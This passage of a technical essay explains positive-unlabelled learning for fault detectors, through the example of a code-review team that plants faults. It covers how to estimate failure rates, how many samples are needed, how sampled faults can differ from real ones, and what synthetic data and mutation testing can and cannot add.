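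Many published methods also choose their settings with the help of labelled negatives, which a PU learner does not have. Wang and colleagues recommend two substitutes. One is accuracy calculated from the error identity, which requires α. The other is the AUROC for sampled failures against unlabelled inputs, which does not. A random unlabelled input is a failure with probability α, and the detector is then equally likely to rank either failure higher, so this substitute equals

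α/2 + (1 − α) × AUROC.

With α = 2% and a true AUROC of 0.90, the measured AUROC is 0.892. Choosing detectors by the measured AUROC finds ones that rank well, but their thresholds can be useless. One algorithm chosen this way had an AUROC of 0.93 on the first CIFAR-10 task but an accuracy of 50%, because it flagged every input.

Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) tested rarer positives in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, using 14 datasets in which positives made up between 1% and 14% of inputs. The table shows average results when a random quarter of the positives were labelled. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.06.

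| Training method | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with the non-negative correction | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Decision trees, treating unlabelled inputs as negative | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Decision trees with the non-negative correction | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Decision trees with Zavitsanos and Paliouras's loss | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Random forest designed for imbalanced PU data | 0.83 | 0.52 |
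| Decision trees with every label | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Their loss gives more weight to inputs the detector currently gets wrong, so a few difficult positives can still influence training. It did well, but the specialized forest did at least as well. The neural networks ranked inputs little better than chance, so a method that works on balanced images may not work on small, imbalanced tables.

The trees in the second row learned to separate labelled from unlabelled inputs and still ranked them poorly. This seems to contradict Elkan and Noto, but their proof assumes a classifier that estimates probabilities correctly. One of the datasets has only 50 positives among 5,000 inputs, so labelling a quarter of the positives gives about a dozen labelled examples. With so few, a flexible classifier probably learns to give low scores to the particular unlabelled positives in its training data.

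Benchmarks usually start from fully labelled data and hide some of the labels. Bekker and Davis point out that testing on fully labelled data is convenient but does not fit the reason for using PU learning. Unlike the code-review team, the experimenters know the true failure rate and can make the sampling representative by hiding labels at random.

### Why the data do not determine the failure rate

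So far α has been 2%, but the team cannot work out this figure from its two measurements. The faults its detector catches cannot outnumber its flags, so α × 0.8 can be at most 0.03. The measurements are therefore consistent with any α up to 3.75%.

| Failure rate | Real faults | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 260 | 13% | 2.7% |
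| 2% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 140 | 53% | 1.8% |
| 3.75% | 375 | 300 | 75 | 0 | 100% | 0.75% |

Never flagging anything gives an error of α. The detector's error is lower only if α is above about 1.9%, so the team cannot tell whether it is.

Other detectors can lower the limit. If a stricter threshold flags 1% of incoming changes and catches 40% of planted faults, α is at most 0.01/0.4, or 2.5%. One way to estimate α is to search for the detector that gives the smallest limit, but such estimates can be too high. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a penalized method by du Plessis and colleagues that aims to remove this bias.

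More data may not be enough to determine the failure rate. If 98 of the 9,800 sound changes have features with exactly the same distribution as those of real faults, the incoming stream looks the same as one with 298 faults. A failure rate of 2.98% then fits the data as well as 2%, however many changes the team collects.

Irreducibility rules out this situation by requiring that the distribution of non-failures not be a mixture of the failure distribution and any other distribution. If this condition holds, the smallest limit over all possible detectors equals α.

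The anchor-set assumption is stronger and easier to use. It requires a group of inputs that are all failures. Suppose every change that removes a certain safety check is faulty, and these changes make up 5% of planted faults and 0.1% of incoming changes. Then α = 0.001/0.05 = 2%. This estimate is based on only ten incoming changes, so its standard error is about 0.6 percentage points.

If the features include the whole change, the set of all faulty changes is an anchor set, because the target function gives each complete change a single label. But this does not help a team that cannot recognise the set. In the encryption scheme based on squares, no efficient detector flags encrypted 1s noticeably more often than encrypted 0s, so every efficient detector gives a limit close to 100%, even though no ciphertext encrypts both a 0 and a 1.

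*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) notes that some studies take the failure rate as known, while others estimate it and only afterwards invoke a condition, such as an anchor set, to justify the estimate. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026), Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori instead assume that some features are independent of each other given the label, which can identify α even without irreducibility.

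A simple case shows how this works. Suppose two warning signs each appear in 60% of faults and 10% of sound changes, and are independent within each group. With α = 2%, each sign appears in 11% of incoming changes and both appear in 1.7%. If the signs were independent in the whole stream, both would appear in 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.21%. The excess of 0.49 percentage points exists because faults tend to have both signs. Some algebra gives

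α/(1 − α) = 0.0049/((0.60 − 0.11) × (0.60 − 0.11)) = 0.0204,

and so α = 2%. The team can measure every number in this calculation. The smallest limit available from the same two signs is 0.017/0.36, or 4.7%. The answer depends on the independence assumption, though. If the signs also tend to appear together in sound changes, the estimate is too high. Hirose and colleagues provide statistical tests of the assumption.

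The number of sampled failures can help estimate α only if the overseer finds those failures in the deployment stream. Elkan and Noto divide the share of inputs with labels by c to obtain α, and note that this is impossible when the two samples come from separate sources. The team can plant as many faults as it likes, so the number of planted faults isn't evidence of how common real ones are. Expert judgement gives a rough estimate at best. In Elkan and Noto's test on protein records, background knowledge suggested that about 10% of the unlabelled records were positive, while a manual check found 348 of 4,906, or 7.1%.

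Training may tolerate an error in the assumed failure rate. Kiryo and colleagues trained their method with assumed rates between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one. On digits, every error made the results worse, but on CIFAR-10 the best results came from a rate 20% too high. They suggest that a higher rate strengthens the non-negative correction, which limits overfitting. Underestimates generally did more harm than overestimates.

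### How many examples the learner needs

*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) gives sample sizes for three cases. In the first, where the class of rules contains a perfect one, a learner needs about d/ε failures and d/ε unlabelled inputs for an error of at most ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For half-planes, with d = 3 and ε = 0.005, this is 600 of each.

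In this case, one round of pessimistic error minimization on the unlabelled inputs is enough, and the learner does not need to know α. The method chooses the rule that flags the fewest inputs while catching every sampled failure. A perfect rule also catches every sampled failure, and it flags a share α of inputs, so the chosen rule flags at most about α. The term q − α in the error identity is therefore at most zero, apart from sampling error, and the error is at most about 2αm. If α is 2% and the rule misses 10% of failures, the error is at most about 0.4%.

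Liu and colleagues had shown in 2002 that these numbers are enough. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that, in the worst case, no method can succeed with substantially fewer failures. Their minimum for unlabelled inputs depends on the claw number, the largest h for which there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs where, for any choice of h inputs, some rule flags exactly the others. Half-planes have a claw number of 1, because a line can cut off any single point on a circle. Rectangles have a claw number of zero, and the classes with that claw number are exactly those learnable from failures alone.

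In the second case, no rule in the class is perfect, but the learner knows α. It can minimize q + 2αm, which differs from the estimated error only by the constant α. To come within ε of the best rule, it needs about d/ε² examples of each kind, or 120,000 for half-planes at the same ε. The number is larger because the learner has to compare rules that all make errors, and the sampling error in a measured share shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that nearly this many examples are necessary, even when the learner knows that exactly half of all inputs are failures.

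An approximate α still gives a useful guarantee. Suppose the learner minimizes q + γm for some γ greater than α. Apart from sampling error, its error is at most

max((γ − α)/α, α/(γ − α))

times that of the best rule. The correct choice, γ = 2α, gives a factor of 1. If the true rate is 2% and the team uses twice its own estimate as γ, any estimate between 1.5% and 3% keeps the factor at 2 or below.

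In the third case the learner has no information about α. Setting γ = 1 then guarantees a factor of

max(α, 1 − α)/min(α, 1 − α),

and Mansouri and Ben-David proved that no learner can guarantee a smaller one. Their proof needs only one point. Suppose every change looks identical to the detector, and that 2% of them are faulty. All the planted faults look like this too, and so does every unlabelled change. If 98% of the changes were faulty instead, the learner would receive exactly the same data. It has to flag either everything or nothing, and whichever it chooses, its error is 98% in one of the two situations. The best rule has an error of 2% in both, so the ratio is 49. Telling the learner that the best possible error is 2% would not help it choose.

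At α = 2%, a factor of 49 guarantees very little. A rule that never flags a change has an error of 2%, so the guarantee improves on it only if the best rule's error is below 2%/49, or about four mistakes in 10,000 changes. γ = 1 is more reasonable for an overseer who worries about misses. In the cost formula, γ corresponds to (k + 1)α, so at this failure rate setting γ = 1 means counting a missed fault as 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

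A smaller version of the same problem remains even if the team knows faults are rare and can rule out a rate of 98%. Suppose every planted fault affects the payment code, 3% of incoming changes also affect it, and the detector has no other feature to use. If 0.1% of all changes are faulty, flagging the payment changes has an error of 2.9% and ignoring them has an error of 0.1%. If 2.9% are faulty, the two errors are reversed. The planted faults and the incoming changes look the same in both cases, so the team could choose the rule with 29 times the error of the other. To choose between the rules, it needs to know something more about how many of the payment changes are faulty.

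## When the sampled failures differ from the real ones

The team assumed in its error formula that planted faults are as varied as real ones and as hard to catch. If planted faults are easier to catch, the detector might catch 80% of them but only 40% of real ones.

| | Equally hard to catch | Natural faults harder |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on planted faults | 80% | 80% |
| Incoming changes flagged | 300 | 300 |
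| Real faults caught | 160 | 80 |
| Real faults missed | 40 | 120 |
| False alarms | 140 | 220 |
| Error | 1.8% | 3.4% |

The team can measure only the first two rows, and those do not change. The detector's error rate is now higher than the 2% error rate of a detector that never flags anything. It is still the better choice if a missed fault is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

The formula is wrong because it uses m, the share of planted faults missed, instead of M, the share of real faults missed. Its estimate is too low by 2α(M − m), which here is 2 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 1.6 percentage points. The upper limit on the failure rate is also too low, because with 40% recall on real faults, 300 flags are consistent with up to 750 real faults rather than 375.

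### Three departures from representative sampling

Mansouri and Ben-David analyse three ways sampled failures can differ from real ones. Under-sampling occurs when every sampled failure is of a kind found in deployment, but some kinds appear too rarely in the sample. For example, the team may plant few timing errors because they are awkward to plant.

A sampler may also produce failures that never occur in deployment. If the team plants a fault in a module that nobody edits any more, the resulting example is correctly labeled, but no incoming change will resemble it.

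Finally, the sampler may be arbitrary, with no limit on how its outputs relate to real failures. Even its labels can be wrong, so strictly speaking it is no longer a failure sampler. For example, a programmer may put a fault in code that never runs, and the program is labeled a failure even though it works as before.

In all three cases the unlabelled inputs still come from deployment, unlike the reference inputs in the smoothed analysis by Lee and colleagues.

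### The coverage ratio

For any set of inputs, we can divide the probability that a sampled failure falls in the set by the probability that a real failure does. The coverage ratio, r, is the smallest value of this fraction over all relevant sets. A set is relevant if it contains exactly the inputs on which two rules in the class disagree. Representative sampling gives r = 1.

Suppose timing errors make up 40% of real faults but only 0.2% of planted ones. Then r is at most 0.002/0.4 = 0.005. This limit applies if two rules in the class can differ only on timing errors. If no rule can separate timing errors from off-by-one errors, a detector that learns to catch off-by-one errors will also catch timing errors, so the shortage of planted timing errors does no harm.

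The ratio r limits how far recall can fall. If r applies to the set of failures that a detector misses, and the detector misses a share m of planted faults, then the share M of real faults it misses is at most m/r. With r = 1/2, a detector that misses 20% of planted faults misses at most 40% of real ones. For recall to fall from 80% to 40%, r must be 1/3 or less, because the share of faults missed triples from 20% to 60%.

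A low ratio also means that the learner needs more sampled failures. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that, if the class contains a perfect rule and the sampled failures differ from the real ones only through under-sampling, a learner needs about d/(rε) failures and d/ε unlabelled inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. One round of pessimistic error minimization is again enough. For half-planes with ε = 0.005, lowering r from 1 to 0.005 raises the number of failures needed from 600 to 120,000, while the number of unlabelled inputs stays at 600.

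The factor of 1/r arises because, for every rule that misses more than a share ε of real failures, the sample must include at least one failure that the rule misses. Those missed failures may have a combined probability of only rε under the sampler, so a large sample is needed to include one for every such rule. In the worst case, no method can succeed with substantially fewer failures, however many unlabelled inputs it has. Mansouri and Ben-David's proof uses a sampler that nearly always produces the same easy failure.

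Planting more timing errors takes much less work than planting 200 times as many faults of every kind. Raising the share of timing errors from 0.2% to 20% increases their ratio to 0.5, but the team first has to realise that timing errors are common.

If the sampler never produces timing errors, r is 0 and no number of planted faults is enough. Suppose 80 incoming changes alter a program's timing and another 80 alter its use of memory. One group is faulty, the other is sound, and the planted faults resemble neither. The data and the failure rate are the same whichever group is faulty. Each of the learner's 160 decisions is wrong in one of the two cases, so it makes at least 80 errors in one of them.

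### Failures that never occur in deployment

Foreign failures can keep a learner from succeeding even when r is 1/2 and the class has a VC dimension of 1. Mansouri and Ben-David's proof uses a class of just two rules. In code-review terms, suppose there are three trillion possible changes. One trillion affect the payment code, and all of them are faulty. The other two trillion are split at random into two equal groups, one faulty and one sound, and nothing about a change shows which group it is in. One rule flags every change, and the other flags only payment changes.

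The team draws half of its planted faults from the payment changes and half from the faulty group. Half of the incoming changes affect the payment code, and the rest come entirely from either the faulty group or the sound group. If they come from the faulty group, flagging everything is correct. If they come from the sound group, the payment rule is correct, and the planted faults outside the payment code are foreign. In that case r is 1/2, because payment changes make up all the real failures but only half of the sampled ones. The wrong rule has an error of 50%.

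The learner can tell the two cases apart only by checking whether any changes appear in both the planted faults and the incoming changes outside the payment code. Such repeats are rare because there are so many possible changes. According to the theorem, the learner needs at least 1.1 million examples in total to reach an error of 5% with 90% confidence. This minimum grows with the square root of the number of possible changes, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every domain. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) had already shown this kind of growth for learners that receive both labels.

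The payment rule classifies every incoming change correctly but misclassifies the foreign faults, so a learner that must catch every planted fault will reject it. If the class had a rule that classified both correctly, the argument for under-sampling would still work, and the guarantee would again weaken by a factor of 1/r. But nobody knows which changes form the faulty group, so the class would need a rule for every possible division, which would give it a VC dimension of a trillion.

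Mansouri and Ben-David discard sampled failures that are far from every unlabelled input, since these may be foreign. Each input is a point with k coordinates between 0 and 1, and the margin w is a distance.

1. Divide the space into boxes with sides of length w/√k.
2. Discard every sampled failure whose box contains no unlabelled input.
3. Among the rules that catch all the remaining sampled failures, choose the one that flags the fewest unlabelled inputs.

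The method assumes that the true label never changes within a distance w of a deployment input, and that the class contains a perfect rule with the same property. Two points in the same box are at most w apart, so if a box contains an unlabelled deployment input, the perfect rule gives the whole box a single, correct label. The perfect rule therefore flags any sampled failure in that box, and step 3 cannot wrongly reject the rule.

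The unlabelled inputs must also cover every box that holds more than a negligible share of the real failures, or step 2 will discard useful examples. There are (√k/w)^k boxes, which grows exponentially with k. The table shows how many samples this takes for w = 0.1, α = 2% and ε = 0.005, again without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions (k) | Boxes | Unlabelled inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
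| 2 | 200 | 2 million |
| 3 | 5,200 | 52 million |
| 5 | 5.6 million | 56 billion |
| 10 | 10^15 | 10^19 |

Some exponential growth in the number of examples is unavoidable. Mansouri and Ben-David placed the two-group example on a grid to derive the minimum number that any method needs. With a margin of 0.1, an error of 5% and 90% confidence, the minimum is about 4,900 examples in ten dimensions and 38 million in twenty. The algorithm uses far more than this, so a better method may exist. But for a program change described by hundreds of features, the current algorithm would need far too many examples, unless a few of the features are enough.

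The algorithm's guarantee also requires about d/(r²ε) sampled failures. One factor of 1/r accounts for samples that land in useless boxes, and the other for poor coverage within the useful boxes. A single factor of 1/r seems to be enough, though, because the two problems offset each other. If only a share p of the samples land in useful boxes, the coverage ratio within those boxes is at least about r/p.

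### Bounds for an arbitrary sampler

Domain adaptation is the problem of learning from one distribution, the source, for use on another, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every rule h in a class satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ.

The distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the source and the target assign to the same relevant set. λ is the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves on the source and the target.

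The proof compares h with the rule h* that achieves λ. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the share of inputs on which the two rules disagree. That share differs between the target and the source by at most half the distance. On the source, the two rules disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share there is at most the sum of their errors.

Mansouri and Ben-David apply this to the learner that minimizes q + γm, the weighted sum of flags and misses. For any sampler and any γ above α, the learner's error is at most

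F × [best error + 2(1 + γ)ε + 2γ(λ + distance)].

- F is the factor given earlier for misjudging the failure rate, which equals 1 when γ = 2α.
- The best error is the lowest that any rule in the class achieves on deployment inputs.
- The term 2(1 + γ)ε allows for sampling error and shrinks as the samples grow.
- Here λ is the smallest total, for any one rule, of the share of real failures missed and the share of sampled failures missed. (The printed definition has the deployment distribution in place of the sampler, but the proof needs the sampler.) It is zero if the class contains the rule that flags everything.
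- The distance is between sampled and real failures. Collecting more data does not reduce it.

With α = 2% and γ = 4%, the bound multiplies the distance by 0.08. If timing errors make up 40% of real faults but 0.2% of planted ones, the distance is at least 0.796, which adds about 6.4 percentage points to the bound. The bound is useless here because never flagging anything guarantees an error of 2%.

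The error formula gives a tighter limit. Suppose that, for every rule, the share of failures it misses differs by at most t between the planted and real faults. The formula's estimate is then off by at most 2αt for any rule, and a learner that minimizes the estimate is within 4αt of the best rule, apart from sampling error. With t = 0.398, 4αt is 3.2 points, which is half the previous limit but still too large to be useful.

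No algorithm can avoid these terms in general. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that neither a small distance nor a small λ is enough by itself, even if each input has the same label in the source and the target. In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains every other point, all labeled 0, and the target contains the points in between, all labeled 1. Any interval has nearly the same probability under both distributions, so the distance is tiny. But a learner that sees only label 0 in the source has no reason to predict label 1 in the target.

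### Measuring coverage without real failures

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues show how to estimate the distance without labels. The overseer takes a sample from each distribution and trains a classifier to tell the samples apart. If the best classifier in the class misassigns 30% of each sample, the estimated distance is 2 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.3), or 0.8. If it does no better than guessing, the estimate is zero.

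Estimating how much the planted faults differ from real failures requires a sample of real failures, which the code-review team does not have. The team cannot use incoming changes instead, because 98% of them are sound, so the classifier would find a large difference even if the planted faults were perfectly representative of real ones. Even with the right samples, the estimate can be poor. For half-planes and 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is above 0.3.

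Incoming changes provide some information about coverage if the team knows the failure rate α. A group that makes up a share s of incoming changes can make up at most s/α of real failures. If database changes are 0.5% of incoming changes and α is 2%, they account for at most 25% of real failures. If they are 10% of planted faults, the ratio of their planted share to their real share is at least 0.10/0.25, or 0.4.

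The team can make this calculation only for groups it can recognise. It can count database changes, but counting timing errors would require the evaluator it lacks. A good ratio for database changes as a whole also doesn't show that the planted database faults resemble the real ones. The coverage ratio is the smallest of these ratios over all relevant sets, so checking a few groups cannot establish it.

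### Corrections for biased selection

Records of past incidents contain real failures, but they over-represent the ones that people notice. In a medical example from Bekker and Davis, a patient's chance of seeing a doctor, and so of having a diagnosis on record, depends on income and symptom severity. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, call labelling that depends on a case's features "selected at random" (SAR). Under SAR, the propensity score e(x), which is the probability that a failure with features x receives a label, can vary with x, whereas under representative sampling it is the same for all failures.

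If the scores are known, weighting the recorded faults gives an unbiased error estimate. Suppose the team's records include 80 of 100 faults that cause crashes and 10 of 100 timing errors. The scores are 0.8 and 0.1, so each recorded crash counts as 1.25 faults and each recorded timing error as 10, which gives 100 of each kind. For each recorded timing error, the method also subtracts nine from the count of inputs it treats as sound, because an average of nine similar faults remain unlabelled.

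Underestimating a score does more harm than overestimating it. If the team thinks it records 2% of timing errors when the true figure is 10%, its ten examples count as 500 faults instead of 100. If it thinks the figure is 50%, they count as 20. *PUe* (2026) also warns that the bias can be large when a wrong score is close to zero. It trains a neural network to estimate the scores, with a penalty to stop the network from giving labelled examples scores near 1 and unlabelled ones scores near 0. When the true score is zero, there are no examples to weight, which is the same problem as r = 0.

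Without further assumptions, the data do not determine the scores, because a group of changes with few recorded faults may contain few faults or many that nobody noticed. Bekker and colleagues assume that the score depends on only some of the features. If it depends only on which module a change affects, the recorded faults in each module are a representative sample of that module's faults, and the team can apply the earlier methods to one module at a time. The team still needs an assumption, such as an anchor set, to find each module's failure rate. In Bekker and colleagues' experiments, estimating the scores and the detector together gave better classifiers than ignoring the bias.

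Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, instead assume that the chance of failure and the propensity score are both logistic functions of the features, with different parameters. They prove that the data then determine both functions. The result depends on the logistic form being correct.

These methods apply to failures found in the deployment stream. For planted faults, the corresponding weight is an input's probability among real failures divided by its probability under the sampler, so computing it again requires knowledge of real failures.

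Giving more weight to labelled examples that resemble deployment inputs avoids this requirement, but it can increase the error. In a pair of examples by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, the labelled inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and all have label 1 except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The learner chooses a threshold and flags everything below it. Deployment inputs all lie above 0.9. Without weighting, the learner sets the threshold at 0.7 and flags none of them, while with weighting it sets the threshold at 1 and flags them all. The learner has the same data in both examples, but the deployment inputs are failures in one and sound in the other. Weighting cuts the error from 100% to zero in the first and raises it from zero to 100% in the second.

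*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) instead assumes that the distribution of sound inputs stays the same between training and deployment, while failures may change completely. The learner needs unlabelled inputs from both periods, the failure rate in each, and labelled failures that represent those in the training period. It first estimates which training inputs are sound, then looks for deployment inputs that the sound training inputs do not account for.

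Suppose a pattern appears in 0.5% of last year's sound changes and 1.5% of this year's incoming changes. At a failure rate of 2%, sound changes with the pattern make up 0.98 × 0.5%, or 0.49%, of incoming changes. The other 1.01 percentage points must be faults, so about two-thirds of this year's changes with the pattern are faulty, even if none of last year's faults had it. But if a new software library has made the pattern more common in sound changes, the method will raise false alarms. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that learning is impossible without further data or assumptions when both classes can change arbitrarily. Planted faults alone do not meet the method's requirements, because the team would still need an unlabelled collection whose faults the planted ones represent.

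## Multiplying failure examples by planting and generation

Suppose the code-review team finds 50 real faults in its incident records. That is too few to train most detectors and gives only a rough estimate of recall. The team can make more examples by altering these faults, planting similar ones in other changes, or sampling from a generative model fitted to the original 50. Each method can produce thousands of examples with little effort. How useful the examples are depends on whether their labels are correct and how closely they resemble real faults.

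### Where the labels come from

A label-preserving transformation changes a failure example in a way that should not affect its label, such as renaming the variables in a faulty program. The new example keeps the original's label, so that label may be wrong if the change does matter. For instance, adding a log message usually leaves a fault in place, but it can slow one part of a program just enough to make a timing error disappear.

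A planted failure is labelled as a failure when it is created, but the label is wrong if the alteration has no effect. For example, changing the loop condition i < n to i != n leaves the program's behavior the same if i starts at 0 and rises by one each time, and n is never negative. Software testers call such a program an equivalent mutant, and no algorithm can identify all of them. If 5% of the team's planted faults are harmless and the detector correctly ignores them, a measured recall of 80% corresponds to a true recall of 84% on the planted faults, because the detector catches 80 of every 95 genuine ones.

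A generative model can learn to produce examples of a requested class, and the request then serves as the label. But the output may not match the request, as when a language model asked for a faulty program returns one that works. The team can test the programs and keep only those that fail, but this also discards programs with faults that the tests miss.

A design can fail a test without having a bug. Mahmud (2026) collected 120 pairs of hardware designs for *RTLReviewBench*, each with one version that passed its tests and one that failed. In six pairs, the failing version was equivalent to the correct one, and the failure came from quirks of the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that 12 AI reviewers had appeared to miss.

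### What generation can add

Suppose a detector flags 40 of 50 real faults, a recall of 80%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 11 percentage points. With 500 real faults and the same recall, it would be about 3.5 points.

The simplest generator draws from the 50 faults at random, with replacement, which statisticians call the bootstrap. A million draws would give a recall very close to 80% and an apparent margin of error below 0.1 points. The true recall could still be 11 points away, because the draws contain only the same 50 faults. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) treats the bootstrap as one kind of synthetic data and argues that synthetic data cannot replace a larger sample in statistical inference.

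A more flexible generator can combine features of the 50 faults in new ways, but it has no information about kinds of fault that are missing from them. A kind that makes up 2% of real faults is absent from 36% of samples of 50. Prior training can fill some of these gaps. For example, a language model trained on millions of programs can write timing errors even if none of the 50 faults is one. The share of timing errors in its output depends on its training data and the team's prompts, and may differ from the share in the team's own changes.

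Some of the benefit of a pretrained generator may come from its pretraining data. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, cite studies of natural images in which real images retrieved from that data matched or beat the generator's synthetic ones as training examples. Transformations also depend on prior knowledge, since someone has to decide which changes are meaningful. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that poor choices can introduce unrealistic patterns.

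A detector's recall on generated faults can differ from its recall on real ones by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions, because the faults it flags form one event. Generating more faults does not reduce this gap. At a distance of 0.1, if recall is 80% on unlimited generated faults, recall on real faults could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Testing on about 61 real faults would give a 95% margin of error of the same size. At a distance of 0.02, the margin shrinks to 2 percentage points, which would take roughly 1,500 real faults to match.

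The 10 points are a worst case, and the actual difference could be zero. But generating more faults reduces only the random error, so it won't help the team find out how large the difference is.

### When generated examples improve training

Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, bounded the gap between a classifier's error on a mixed training set and its error on real inputs. Let d be the total variation distance, m the number of real examples and g the number of generated examples for each real one. One part of the bound is

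g/(1 + g) × d.

This part rises towards d as g grows, while the rest of the bound shrinks towards zero. Under this bound, generation speeds up learning only if d falls faster than the larger of 1/√m and β log m as m grows. The stability constant β is the most that replacing one training example can change the loss on any input.

Zheng and colleagues found that their bound for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, does not meet this condition. They concluded that GAN images help little when real examples are plentiful, but can still reduce error substantially when real examples are few and the classifier overfits. Their experiments on the CIFAR-10 images were consistent with this. GAN images helped classifiers trained without standard transformations such as flipping. With those transformations, images from a basic GAN always lowered accuracy, and images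 from a much better GAN gave no clear gain. Images from a diffusion model, which generates them by gradually removing noise, improved accuracy even with those transformations. The theory provides only upper bounds on error, so it does not prove that GAN images can't help when the training set is large.

Kua and Song extended the bound to the gap between a classifier's error and that of the best rule in its class. Generated data add 2g/(1 + g) × d to this bound and reduce a sampling term from √(ln(1/δ)/m) to √(ln(1/δ)/((1 + g)m)). With δ = 0.05, 50 real examples and one generated example for each real one, the sampling term falls from 0.245 to 0.173, so generation lowers the sum of the two terms only if d is below about 0.07. With 5,000 real examples, d would have to be below about 0.007. These figures leave out constants and three other parts of the bound, so the team could not use them to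 decide whether to generate, but they illustrate why a generator of fixed quality becomes less useful as real examples accumulate.

Kua and Song trained four kinds of generator using only the classifier's own training images, then added between 0.2 and 8 generated images for each real one. They tested four classifiers on six datasets. They could not measure d, so they used a lower limit on it, the largest difference between any classifier's error on real and generated images. Generators with a higher limit tended to help less on five of the six datasets. On the two CIFAR datasets, the most accurate classifier gained least. Ordinary transformations such as cropping and rotating achieved most of the largest gains with the same amount of training.

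The best amount of synthetic data may therefore lie between none and as much as possible. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, 2025) predicts that test error first falls and then rises as the synthetic share grows.

A distance of 0.1 may also be optimistic. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that classifiers could separate real images from the output of four generators almost perfectly. That puts the distance close to 1, where a bound based on it allows any recall. Yet errors on real and synthetic test images usually rose and fell together. The paper does not settle why, but one possibility is that many differences between the images are irrelevant to the task. It still calls synthetic test error an unreliable proxy and recommends real data for validation and for choosing between models. For the code-review team, this is a reason to train on planted faults and save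 the 50 real ones for testing.

### Fault seeding

Testers sometimes use planted faults to estimate how many natural faults a program contains. Suppose colleagues plant 100 faults, and the testers find 80 of them along with 40 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have found 80% of the natural faults, so the program had 40/0.8 = 50 and 10 remain. If natural faults are half as likely to be found, the testers have found only 40% of them, so the program had 100, of which 60 remain.

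Sampling error matters much less here. With 100 planted faults, the 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, which puts the first estimate between about 46 and 55. Planting 10,000 faults would narrow that range but would not help the testers choose between 50 and 100.

This method works only because testers can recognise a natural fault when they find one, for instance because the program crashes. The code-review team cannot confirm its detector's flags, so it has the 80% but no count of confirmed natural faults to use in place of the 40.

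Natural faults may also be easier to find than planted ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, studied 132 faults that ten people had planted by hand, as realistically as possible, in seven small programs, and 38 real faults from a European Space Agency program. No program contained both kinds, so they added automatically generated faults to all eight for comparison. They concluded that the generated faults resembled the real ones, and that the hand-planted faults were harder to detect than the real ones. If that were true in the seeding example, the testers might already have found every natural fault. But all the real faults came from one program, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

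### Mutants and real faults

The automatically generated faults in that study were mutants, copies of a program with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a < in place of a >. Mutation testing measures the share of mutants that a set of tests detects. It relies on the coupling effect, the idea that tests which detect simple faults will also detect more complex ones.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, the researchers compared two sets of tests, identical except that only one included a test that exposes the fault, to see whether that test also exposed additional mutants. In 73% of cases it did, meaning the fault was coupled to mutants. Another 10% of the faults would need new or stronger mutation rules, and the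 remaining 17%, about 61 faults, were not coupled to mutants at all. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code they ran.

The researchers started with 1,179 candidate fixes and kept those that they could reproduce with a test and separate from other edits, so these faults were not a random sample. Intermittent faults, such as timing errors, are probably under-represented. Fraser and Just later analysed almost 15 million mutants in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) and found further evidence of coupling, this time with high-priority faults that developers had fixed.

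Language models can produce a wider range of mutants than fixed rules can. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compared the two approaches on 851 real Java bugs. They counted a bug as matched if at least one mutant failed the tests that reveal the bug, and a mutant as coupled if it failed any of those tests.

| Source of mutants | Real bugs matched | Mutants coupled to the bug | Mutants that compile |
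|---|---|---|---|
| PIT, a rule-based tool | 40.1% | 23.5% | 100% |
| Major, a rule-based tool | 66.9% | 38.9% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3, filling in masked code | 69.3% | 52.0% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, shown six real bugs | 91.1% | 50.8% | 77.6% |

The last method matched the most bugs, but nearly half its mutants were not coupled to the bug. Language models also produced more mislabelled examples. When GPT-4o was given the same six-bug prompt, 3.1% of its mutants were equivalent to the original program, compared with 2.0% of Major's. Most of the real bugs predate the models' training, so some models may have seen them. Wang and colleagues included 246 newer bugs to reduce this problem, but DeepSeek-V3 was released after those too.

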